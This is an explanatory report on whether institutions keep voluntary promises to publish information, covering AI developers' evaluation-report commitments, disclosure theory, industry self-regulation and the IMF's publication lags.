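# Whether Powerful Institutions Keep Voluntary Promises to Publish, on Time and in Full

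## What counts as honouring a promise to publish

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to report publicly on the capabilities of its most advanced AI models and to be open about how it assesses their risks. In March 2025, it released one of those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a safety report. Critics accused Google of breaking its promise, and Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025).

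A voluntary disclosure commitment is a public promise to publish specified information that the law does not require the promiser to publish. Governments commit to putting their budgets online, drug companies to posting clinical trial results, and international bodies to releasing the papers that go to their boards. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, began making such commitments in 2023. They mainly promise to publish the results of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, or of how it behaves, that help the developer judge its risks. These results appear in an evaluation report, which companies call a system card, a model card or a risk report.

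Whether an institution has honoured a promise to publish depends on whether it published the document, how late it did so, and what the document contained. A company may publish everything months late, or publish on time but leave out important pages.

The trigger is the event from which delay is measured, such as a board meeting, the completion of a trial or the release of a model. Publication lag is the number of days from the trigger to publication. The publication rate is the share of the documents due that the institution has published by a stated date. Content is harder to measure. One approach is to count modifications, which are deletions, corrections or additions made to a document before publication. But readers normally see only the final text, so they can count modifications only where the institution keeps a record of them and lets readers see it.

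### The parts of a promise

*Background on Compliance Assessments*, from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, defines a commitment as a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent". The definition used for the group's *G7/8 Commitment Data Sets, 1975-2006* allows a commitment to include a timetable but does not require one. A promise to publish can therefore count as a commitment even if it has no date, although nobody can show that it is late.

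An outsider can establish a breach only if there is a party that makes the promise, a document, a trigger, a deadline, a list of exceptions, and someone who judges. Public finance has a standard with all of these. PEFA's *PI-9. Public access to fiscal information* is one indicator in an international framework for assessing how governments manage money. To meet its first element, a government must publish its complete budget proposal within one week of submitting it to the legislature. A government that limits access has to justify doing so, and the assessors note its justification in their report. Two strangers would probably reach the same verdict if they had the submission date, the publication date, and a copy of the documents.

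Each part missing from a promise gives the promiser a defence. Without a deadline, it can describe a missing document as on its way indefinitely. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson called the Gemini report "forthcoming". Without an agreed trigger, the promiser can maintain that the clock has not started. TIME reported that a Google product head explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental", when the company had already opened the model to all its free users. If nobody has specified the document, six pages may satisfy the promise as well as two hundred. And if nobody has the job of judging whether the promise was kept, there is no one to settle a disagreement between the promiser and its critics.

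*Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published by the campaign group PauseAI and signed by lawmakers, accuses Google of breaking its promise over Gemini. It also asks Google to define "deployment" as the moment when the public can use a model, and to set a timeline for all future evaluation reports. The lawmakers seem to have understood that the original promise had no usable trigger or deadline for publication.

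### What AI developers promised

Three texts contain most of what frontier AI developers promised about evaluation results before legislatures began to act.

The earliest is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which seven companies accepted that July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI also reprinted the commitments on its own website. Under item 6, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations conducted, significant limitations in performance, a discussion of societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

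The promise covers only models "within scope", which the July and September 2023 versions define differently. In July the scope was models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied the promise to any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. A company that releases its best model yet, when a competitor already has a better one, therefore owes a report under the September wording but not under the July wording. Both versions leave out a company's second-best models, however many people use them.

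In October 2023 the G7 governments issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Action 3 calls for "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases", including details of evaluations and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). The code is broader than the White House text in one respect, because it does not limit its scope by how powerful a model is relative to others. It is weaker as a promise because governments wrote it, as guidance on what organisations "should" do and in a manner "commensurate to the risks". Nolan and Kahn list Google among the companies that committed to comply with it. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, observe that companies have not signed it in the way that they signed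 certain national commitments. Anyone who wants to hold a particular company to the code must therefore first find that company's own statement of support.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit clearly list the sixteen companies that agreed to them, which come from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text. Some press reports, including those of Nolan and TIME, place the summit in February 2024, but the UK government's official page of the same title (2024) lists its publication date as 21 May 2024 and the addition of further signatories as 7 February 2025.

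In the Seoul text, companies promise to publish a safety framework, which is a policy stating which risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. They do not promise a separate evaluation report for each model. The phrase "publicly report" appears in a paragraph on best practice and applies to capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Risk assessment comes under clause VII, in which companies undertake to "provide public transparency" on how they carry out clauses I to VI.

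| Text and clause | What the company is to publish | Date | Exception or qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, item 6 | A report for each significant new public release in scope | None | Dangerous-capability evaluations only as far as disclosure is responsible |
| Hiroshima, action 3 | Transparency reports for all new significant releases | None | "Should"; commensurate to the risks |
| Hiroshima, action 5 | Governance and risk management policies | None | "Should"; commensurate to the risks |
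| Seoul, opening paragraph | A safety framework for severe risks | By the next AI summit, in France | None |
| Seoul, best-practice paragraph | Capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses | None | None |
| Seoul, clause VII | How the company carries out clauses I to VI | None | Increased risk; sensitive commercial information |
| Seoul, clause VIII | How outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all" | None | None |

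Only the promise to publish a safety framework carries a date. As the summit closed, the UK government repeated that companies without a published framework would publish one before the summit in France in February 2025. An outsider can check this by counting. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found published policies from twelve companies at a time when twenty had signed. At most 60% of signatories had therefore published, because some of the twelve may not have signed. The texts alone do not allow a similar count of late evaluation reports, because no clause on evaluation results sets a deadline. The White House and Hiroshima texts do tie reports to releases, so a reader may fairly expect both at the same time, but this is an inference about the promise's purpose, and a company can dispute it.

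### Exceptions, and who applies them

The White House text makes a fairly narrow exception for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which companies are to publish "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The case for it is obvious, since a detailed account of how a model helped a tester towards a biological weapon could help someone make one.

The Seoul exception in clause VII covers far more. Companies owe the public transparency except where this "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" and would do so "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In practice, the company weighs the harm against the benefit itself, and the clause does not require it to mark what it leaves out. A gap in a report may be a proper use of the exception or a test that the company never ran. PEFA avoids this ambiguity by requiring a government to justify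 its limits on access. Some institutions go further and make publication the default. Under the International Monetary Fund's rule of presumed publication, a document should appear unless the party it concerns objects or withholds consent.

Under clause VII, a company that keeps information from the public "should still share" it in more detail with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, reads this clause together with clause I, in which companies undertake to assess risks across a model's life, including, as appropriate, before and during training. Together, the two clauses suggest that a company may owe somebody information long before it releases anything. The public cannot see whether this private sharing happens.

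Clause VIII is more useful to a critic. It concerns the government institutes and independent organisations that test a developer's model, and other outsiders such as academics. The exception in clause VII covers only clauses I to VI, so it does not apply here. A company that used no external evaluator could comply by writing one sentence saying so. This may be why PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* alleges an explicit violation only of clause VIII, on the ground that Google would not say whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accuses Google of violating only the spirit of clause I. Even the charge under clause VIII depends on how long one thinks a company may take to answer, since that clause has no date either.

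None of the three texts appoints anyone to judge whether the promises are kept. When the White House announced its commitments, Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. In the Hiroshima code, the G7 governments agreed to develop proposals for monitoring tools. Under Clause VIII of the Seoul text, companies are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they follow their own frameworks.

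Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on whether they had shown that they met each one. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations from public material, with a quotation to support each score, and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The team names ambiguity in the commitments as a core reason for the disagreements, along with uneven documentation by the companies. The researchers settled the disagreements through discussion, but a company that disliked its score could reasonably reopen many of them. Companies also assess themselves, and Meta claimed credit on information sharing for material it had released to everyone. The researchers gave it no credit for this because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as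 completion, and suggest that companies might publish a report, six months after signing, on what they have done.

### Measuring lateness without flattering the late

Even with a clear trigger, the choice of statistic can change how well an institution appears to have kept its promise. Suppose an institution owes ten documents, all triggered on the same date. A year later, seven have been published, after 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 days, and the other three have not.

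The publication rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The seven published documents have a mean lag of 18 days (126 days divided by 7). The median lag over all ten is 23 days, midway between the fifth-fastest document (20 days) and the sixth (26 days). The three missing documents rank last because any lag they eventually have will be longer than a year. A mean over all ten can't be calculated because those three have no lag to add.

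An institution that advertises an average of 18 days is telling the truth about seven documents and nothing about the other three. The mean also rewards withholding. If the institution had never published its slowest document, its average would have improved, and it would have improved again without the second slowest:

| Documents published | Publication rate | Mean lag of those published | Median over all ten |
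|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 18 days | 23 days |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 14.3 days | 23 days |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 12 days | None: the sixth document has no date |

In the last row, half the documents are missing, yet the mean lag is at its shortest. The median does not improve, and it can no longer be calculated once half the documents are missing, which alerts readers to the problem. A mean lag should therefore always appear beside the publication rate.

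The date of the count matters too. An observer who looked on day 20 would also find five documents and a mean of 12 days, regardless of what the institution published later. A document still missing at the count has a lag of at least the time elapsed (statisticians call this censored), and a comparison between institutions is fair only if each has had the same time to publish. Some monitors avoid the problem by including a deadline in their definition of publication. According to CEA's *What is the Open Budget Survey 2017?*, the survey, which covers 115 countries, treats a budget document as publicly available only if it is online within a time-frame consistent with good practice. With a 14-day limit, the institution in the example would score 30%, because it published only three documents in time. Both 30% and 70% are correct, but a reader who does not know which rule produced the figure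 can easily misread it.

The publication rate also depends on which documents are listed as due, so an institution that can shorten the list can raise its rate without publishing anything. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Nolan reports OpenAI's argument that its own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The argument has some force under the White House wording, but accepting it takes a missing report off the list. If the institution in the example could remove its three missing documents from the list of ten, its publication rate would be 100%.

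### Who counts as a champion

Institutions that promise openness often urge it on others as well. A champion is an institution that publicly advocates disclosure, for example by sponsoring a pledge, signing it early or urging it on others. Evidence can show whether champions keep their own promises better than other institutions do, provided that they are chosen without regard to their records. Champions will look reliable if an observer picks institutions with good records, and unreliable if the observer picks advocates because a lapse has put them in the news.

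The remedy is to settle the list of champions before measuring anyone's disclosures. The observer first records a dated act of advocacy, then measures the institution's own disclosures, counting only documents whose trigger fell after that date. The same measures are applied to comparable institutions that did no advocating. By this test the British government became a champion no later than autumn 2023, when, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, it encouraged developers to publish their safety policies ahead of its summit on 1 and 2 November. Inflection AI qualifies through *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement of support it issued when the code came out.

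The PauseAI letter's signatories were particularly troubled that Google had helped to establish the standards it was now abandoning. That may be a fair complaint about Google, but it isn't evidence about companies that help set standards in general, because the campaigners chose Google after the alleged breach. They also chose it partly for convenience. The director of PauseAI's British branch told TIME that they had concentrated on Google because its AI laboratory has its headquarters in London.

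Comparing companies by when they signed is a rough version of the proper test. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that accepted the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0% across all the indicators at the end of 2024, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. The early signatories' lead is smaller on the seven indicators for public reporting, where the averages work out at about 75% and 61%. Inflection, which signed early and also supported the Hiroshima code, scored 43% on public reporting and 36.7% overall, both below the later group's averages.

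These figures favour the champions, but they do not show that advocacy changed anyone's behaviour. Both groups had more than 15 months between signing and scoring, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They also searched back to the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn some credit for things it had published before it signed. A stricter comparison would count only what each company published from the day it signed.

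## What disclosure theory and experiments predict

Institutions do not publish everything, although economic theory gives a reason to expect that they would, even without promising to. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that anyone with good news and the means to prove it will publish. Readers will then take silence as bad news, which pushes even those with mediocre news to publish. Some part of this argument must fail in practice, and the several ways it can fail would lead to different patterns of silence and delay.

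### Why everyone should disclose

In a simple disclosure model, a sender knows the quality of something, such as a product or a safety record. Quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. A receiver knows this range but not the true value. The sender can prove the value or stay silent, but it cannot lie. It wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible.

Suppose that every sender stays silent at first. The receiver can only guess the average, 50, so every sender with a quality above 50 does better by proving it. Once they have disclosed, only senders between 0 and 50 are still silent, and the receiver's guess drops to 25. Senders between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing, the guess drops to 12.5, and so on down to zero. Economists call this unravelling. It happens because the receiver assumes that any silent sender is average for the silent group, so the best sender in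 that group gains by disclosing.

The argument requires that disclosure costs nothing, that receivers know the sender has evidence, and that they draw the right conclusion from silence.

### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure, such as the harm a firm suffers when competitors read what it publishes. Let that cost be 10 points. A sender of quality q who discloses ends up with q − 10. If everyone below a threshold t stays silent, the receiver values silence at the average of that group, t/2. A sender exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

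t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

A sender at 30 discloses because it nets 20 after the cost of 10, whereas silence would bring it only 10. A sender at 15 would net only 5 by disclosing, so it stays silent and gets 10. The one sender in five below the threshold of 20 stays silent, even though receivers fully understand the situation. In this example the threshold is twice the cost, so once the cost reaches 50, nobody gains by disclosing.

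*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's finding that the disclosure threshold rises with the cost of disclosure and falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. An institution should therefore find it easier to withhold a vague assessment than a clear number.

The model can also explain lateness. Christina Zhu points out in her slides on the model that the cost of disclosing could fall over time, which would lower the threshold. If the cost in the example falls from 10 to 5 after six months, the threshold falls from 20 to 10, and senders between 10 and 20 publish six months later than those above 20. Their news is worse than the news published promptly but better than the news that is never published.

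### When some senders have nothing to show

Ronald Dye's model of 1985 makes disclosure free again but supposes that some senders have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. Let this be true of half of them. Out of 200 senders, 100 have no evidence, and their average quality is 50. The other 100 know their quality, and those below a threshold t stay silent. Because every quality is equally likely, there are t of these, with an average of t/2. The receiver cannot tell the two groups apart and values silence at their combined average:

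(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t).

An informed sender at the threshold gets the same payoff from silence as from disclosing, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is t = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.4.

Informed senders below about 41 can therefore hide among the uninformed. Of the 141 or so silent senders, 100 have no evidence, so a critic who accused them all of concealment would be wrong about 71% of them. If only a tenth of senders lacked evidence, the threshold would fall to about 24, and about 68% of silent senders would be concealing evidence.

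How much a reader should infer from silence depends on how plausible it is that the sender has nothing to disclose. When the board of an international body has discussed a paper, everyone knows the paper exists, but outsiders cannot be as sure that a missing safety test result exists unless the company has promised to list the tests it did not run.

### How people treat silence in the laboratory

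Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling with a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not revealed. The researchers also recorded players' stated beliefs to compare them with their behaviour.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders appear to have anticipated this, since their expectations of what receivers would do were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

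A minority of trusting receivers can keep a substantial share of senders silent. In the first example, disclosure has no cost and every sender has evidence. If a quarter of receivers treat silence as no news and guess 50, while the rest correctly guess t/2, the average guess about a silent sender is 12.5 + 0.375t. This equals t when t is 20, so as many senders stay silent as with a disclosure cost of 10.

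Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Readers of institutional reports are often in that position, because they rarely find out what a missing document would have shown. However, the participants were students playing for small sums, and professional readers such as regulators or investors may be harder to fool.

### Why a champion might delay its own documents

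None of this yet explains why an institution that champions disclosure by others would publish its own documents late. Part of the reason may be that it gains reputation on the day it signs a pledge, when ministers and journalists are watching. The burden of keeping the pledge comes later, one document at a time, when few people are watching. Championing openness may also make readers more charitable about the institution's own silences, so each delay would do less damage to its reputation.

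A pledge can also help keep regulators away. Jennifer Nash reviewed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that citizens and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. If the announcement alone calms the public, the signatories have less reason to follow through.

Weak performers also have reason to join a scheme for cover. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on a whole industry rather than on individual firms. A poor performer can therefore join, share in the reputation that better firms create, and do little itself.

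Researchers could test this in the American chemical industry. In October 1989, after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation, its main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside verification and had expelled no member for falling short.

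King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They could include both groups because the Environmental Protection Agency collected emissions reports from the plants of members and nonmembers. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared emissions at each of 3,606 plants with the level predicted from its size and line of business. The plants belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

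Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted heavily for their sector, belonged to a dirtier sector, were larger, or had a well-known name and so had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox argue that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes companies look alike, which leaves outsiders less able to single out the worst. But they found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving.

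Membership did not speed up improvement. In the simpler regressions, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though this method can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence that joining brought no benefit is therefore fair, and the evidence that it did harm is much weaker. Over the same years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50%. Non-members improved faster after 1990 while members kept their earlier pace, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more for non-members by drawing attention to them.

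King and Lenox acknowledge that more careful reporting could also explain the joining pattern, because it would make members look dirtier. Reducing pollution is also different from publishing a document. The study supports the warning that a pledge without sanctions can attract weak performers, but it does not show that pledges always do. Among the companies that accepted the White House commitments on AI, early signatories scored better than later ones.

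The industry replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with mandatory third-party verification. King also saw a need for clear and impartial evaluation. He wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on such evaluation and on pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation.

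### When a pledge tells readers nothing

Melnick (2025), in *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision*, models arrangements such as the Paris Agreement on climate change, in which governments choose their own commitments and an international body publishes them but cannot enforce them. He concludes that the pledges carry no information and do not change how much effort governments make.

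The model has two types of political leader. Honest leaders share the typical voter's preferences, while captured leaders also serve special interests and find effort more burdensome. A leader first makes a pledge, which takes no effort. The international body then publishes an imperfect report of the pledge, and the leader decides how much effort to make. Voters see the report and a rough indication of the effort, and they re-elect the leader if they think the leader is at least as likely to be honest as a challenger.

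In one of Melnick's illustrations, voters expect effort of 2.5 from honest leaders and 1.5 from captured ones. Without a report, they re-elect a leader whose results exceed the midpoint, 2. Suppose they believe that honest leaders make ambitious pledges, which the report scores as 1, and captured leaders make modest ones, scored as 0. With Melnick's illustrative noise levels, and expected effort held fixed, a reading of 1 lowers the bar for re-election to 1.5 and a reading of 0 raises it to 2.5. Captured leaders would then make ambitious pledges too, so the voters' belief would be wrong. Honest leaders would in turn want to distinguish themselves from the imitators. In equilibrium, both types make ambitious pledges equally often, voters ignore the report, and the bar returns to 2.

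A more accurate report does not help, because the pledge it reports on is uninformative. Leaders in the model make more effort than they would on policy grounds alone, since voters reward results, but they would do so even without the international body.

The result depends on two assumptions: leaders give up nothing by pledging, and nobody punishes them for the breach itself. Melnick notes other work in which international shaming at the review stage does affect effort. The model also concerns effort, which voters observe only imperfectly, whereas anyone can check a publication date. It probably applies best to promises that specify no document or deadline. For those, it predicts that champions will publish no sooner or later than anyone else.

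### Delay without concealment

An institution can also publish late for reasons unrelated to how its documents make it look, such as the need for other parties' consent. A document may contain information from a government, a business partner or an external evaluator, and each may have a right to see it before publication. Suppose that five parties must clear a report and each independently has a 90% chance of replying within a month. The chance that all five reply in that time is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. About four in ten reports would therefore take more than a month to clear, even though every party is fairly prompt.

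Checking takes time too. A wrong figure about a country's debts or a drug's side effects could do more harm than a few weeks' delay. Long and technical documents need more checking than short ones, and staff may recheck results they did not expect. If unexpected results tend to be bad ones, honest checking will delay bad news, just as concealment would.

A shortage of staff can cause long delays even when nobody objects to what a document says. If a team can prepare four documents a month for publication and five arrive, twelve will be waiting after a year, and the next to arrive will wait three months. Institutions that promise to publish more may be especially prone to this problem, because they give their staff more to process. A second team would fix it, so the delay is a matter of budget, but not paying for that team is still a choice by an institution that boasts of its openness.

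In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson study what governments do with evidence about whether others are keeping international agreements. They call information sensitive when releasing it widely would let others change their behaviour in harmful ways, and call that harm an adaptation cost. For instance, if a government publishes an intercepted phone call, the target can switch to another channel.

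During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States won political support by revealing intelligence about Soviet missiles. An internal assessment the next year concluded that the disclosures had made it harder for the country to collect intelligence. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but it did not disclose them, even though publicity would have helped to stop the programme.

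Carnegie and Carson's Canadian example is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that withheld information is unfavourable. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry, the Canadian government had a lot of information that could have helped to clear it, but it withheld much of this, which made it look guiltier. Business secrets such as production costs and customer lists can be sensitive in the same way as intelligence, because competitors can exploit them.

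Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations can ease the problem by acting like a bank vault, receiving sensitive information in confidence and acting on it without publishing it. They concede that this gives informed governments discretion over what to share, and so a quiet form of power. They also accept that the case for secrecy is weak when others cannot adapt to the information or when it will come out anyway, because releasing it then does little harm. Their cases concern governments that hold evidence about compliance, so they are a better justification for withholding particular details than for delaying a whole report by a year.

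### Observable differences

Several of these causes may operate at once. Readers can identify them from a series of documents, but rarely from a single late one, because each explanation predicts something about which documents are late and when.

| Explanation | What an observer should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding bad news | Late documents contain worse news than prompt ones | Good and bad news are equally late |
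| Reputation at signing | Publication slows as public attention moves on | The lag stays the same whether or not anyone is watching |
| Forestalling regulation | Pledges cluster when legislators threaten to act, and compliance weakens when the threat recedes | Compliance holds up after the threat has gone |
| Cover for weak performers | Signatories had worse records than others before they signed | Their earlier records were as good or better |
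| Consent | Documents that need nobody's agreement appear promptly | Those documents are just as late |
| Checking | The lag grows with length and technical difficulty | Short, simple documents take as long |
| Staff capacity | The lag grows with the number of documents waiting and shrinks when staff numbers rise | Favourable documents jump the queue |
| Dangerous information | Gaps are confined to particular details, including flattering ones | The institution still withholds details that are already public |

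Publication dates alone can't show whether bad news comes late, because an observer can judge only the documents that have appeared, and those that never appear may contain the worst news. Comparing the timing of good and bad news gives much stronger evidence when withheld documents later come out through a leak, an audit or a new law. The comparison must also account for length and difficulty, because longer and harder documents take more time to check, and that delay can look like concealment.

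Danger and embarrassment are harder to separate as reasons for delay, because the same finding can be both dangerous and embarrassing. A report that an AI model helped testers plan a cyberattack could help criminals and hurt the company's image. The two explanations lead to different predictions about other material. An admission that the company skipped a test is embarrassing but usually gives an attacker little help, so public safety is a poor reason to delay it. A detailed account of a model's unusual skill at finding software flaws might impress customers and also help attackers. If a company publishes that account promptly but holds back the admission, danger is unlikely to be its main reason for delay.

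## The International Monetary Fund's record of its own publications

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty and reviews the economies of its member countries. In 2005 its board asked staff for regular figures on how the IMF was applying its publication policy. Staff now record how many days pass between the board's consideration of each report and its publication, and how many changes governments request and obtain. Outsiders can use these figures to test whether reports come out late because of waiting for government consent, editing or a shortage of staff.

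### From board paper to public document

The Article IV report is the best known of these documents. Article IV of the IMF's founding treaty requires it to monitor its members' economic policies, so its economists visit each country, usually once a year, question officials and write an assessment. The report goes to the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries. The IMF calls both Article IV reports and reports on its loans "country papers".

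Under the IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026), staff may not negotiate a report with the government or, with a few exceptions, show it a draft. Once the report has gone to the board, the government can ask for three kinds of change, including corrections and additions. A correction fixes a factual error, an ambiguous sentence or a misstatement of the government's views. An addition gives the government's view on a major issue where the report had none, and should be no more than 30 or 40 words per topic area. Both change the board's version as well as the public one.

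A deletion changes only the public version, and the board still considers the full text. The government can have information deleted only if it is not already public, and only on two grounds, which do not include political sensitivity. The material must either be specific enough to risk disrupting markets in the near term or give operational details of a policy that the government could not carry out properly if those details came out early.

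Governments should request corrections and deletions at least two business days before the board meets. The IMF normally accepts requests up to a week after the meeting, with stricter rules for corrections, and considers none after 28 days. Staff may not make a correction simply to persuade a government to publish.

The last step is to get the member's consent. According to the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024), the founding treaty requires a member's agreement before the institution publishes a document that includes the board's views on that member. The IMF therefore cannot keep its promise to publish by itself, and its record partly reflects its members' behaviour.

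### How publication became the default

The IMF's publication policy dates from the 1990s. At first a country's report appeared only if its government chose to release it. In 2004 the IMF adopted a policy it calls "voluntary but presumed", under which it expects to publish a report but the government may still refuse. In 2009 it extended this policy to its assessments of countries' financial systems. The publication rate for those assessments was 63% in 2006–08, 73% in 2009–12 and 86% in 2014–22, according to the IMF's background paper on trends for the 2024 review. There were only 4 to 16 assessments a year in the last period, so one refusal can move the annual rate by several points.

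The presumption of publication is stronger for loan reports, because the IMF's managing director will generally not recommend a loan to the board unless the borrower agrees to publish the report on it. The IMF applied this rule to exceptionally large loans and one type of credit line before extending it to all loan reports in 2013. By then governments were already publishing about 95% of loan reports, so the change could raise the rate only slightly. In 2014–22 the rate was 99%.

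Under the policy, a government's silence counted as consent to publish other reports unless the government had opted out of that arrangement. But staff still asked governments for explicit consent, as the IMF acknowledges, and the policy set no deadline for an answer.

The board closed most of this gap in November 2024. If it discusses an Article IV report on 1 March, for example, and the government has not objected by the end of the meeting, the IMF treats the government as having consented and publishes the report promptly. A government that asks for more time has until 15 March, and can ask once more for an extension to 29 March. Silence on either date counts as consent. If the government objects at any point, the IMF posts a notice on its website that the government has not consented, and leaves it there until the report is published.

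Twenty-seven members, among them Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, have opted out, so their silence still blocks publication. However, the IMF now posts a notice after 14 days, or 28 if requests for changes are pending, that the government has not decided. Every member can still refuse to publish, but the refusal is now made public. Some directors objected that requiring press releases to state a government's intentions was inconsistent with voluntary publication. A few others wanted to abolish the opt-out.

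### How late the reports are

Over the period covered by the figures, governments withheld fewer reports and the average delay fell by two-thirds. The last column comes from the IMF's *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026), and the others come from the 2024 background paper.

| Country papers | 2006–08 | 2009–12 | 2014–22 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication rate | 87% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
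| Average publication lag | 42 days | 33 days | 16 days | 14 days |
| Average lag, advanced economies | 14 days | 9 days | 6 days | 6 days |
| Published after more than two months | 18% | 13% | 4% | 4% |

In 2013 the IMF defined prompt publication as publication within 14 days of the board's consideration. Governments and staff met that standard for 45% of country papers in 2009–12 and 67% in 2014–22. In the later period, 12% of papers took more than 28 days. The average time to publication fell from 42 days in 2009 to 32 in 2012, before the new standard, which may have contributed to the further fall to 13 days in 2019. The average has not improved since.

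Few reports in 2023 took close to the average of 14 days. The IMF also lists 217 individual publication lags, a slightly larger set than the set it used for the average. The median lag on this list is 7 days and the mean is 14.5. Ten reports came out on the day of the board's decision. Four took more than 150 days: those on the United Arab Emirates (152), Kiribati (154), St. Lucia (196) and Türkiye (212). Without these four, the mean would be 11.4 days.

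This mean lag excludes unpublished documents. In June 2024, five members still had at least one Article IV report or financial-system assessment from 2023 unpublished: Bahrain, Djibouti, El Salvador, Panama and Zimbabwe. Governments withheld 65 of 1,628 country papers in 2014–22, and five countries accounted for about 42% of those withheld: Antigua and Barbuda, Bahrain, Brunei, Oman and Turkmenistan.

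The cut-off also gives reports discussed early in the year more time to appear. The IMF counts a document as published if it appears within six months of the end of the year in which the board discussed it. A report discussed in January has more than 17 months, while one discussed in late December has only six. With so few reports missing, this cannot change the overall rate much.

Since 2013 the IMF has left reports out of the "What's New" section of its website if they are published more than 90 days after the board considers them. It does this to avoid presenting old information as new, which is fair to readers, who might otherwise mistake a seven-month-old forecast for a current one. But the policy also gives a government that wants little attention for an unwelcome report a reason to wait.

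### Why staff blame late consent

IMF staff tested whether arguments over wording were holding up publication by checking whether late reports from 2018–22 still had unsettled requests for changes when the deadline passed. Among reports published more than 28 days after the board considered them, only 11% had requests that the IMF settled after day 28. In most of these cases, the government submitted its final request after day 28, so the IMF's handling of that request could not have caused the original delay. Reports that took between 14 and 28 days showed much the same pattern at the 14-day mark.

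Staff also doubt that governments reply late because they lack capacity. Sixteen countries had four or more reports delayed beyond 28 days in 2014–22, and only two of them were small developing states. Long delays among poorer and smaller countries were mostly one-offs. Staff found little sign of editing or capacity problems, so they concluded that governments were slow to consent. This is an argument by elimination, since the IMF does not publish consent dates.

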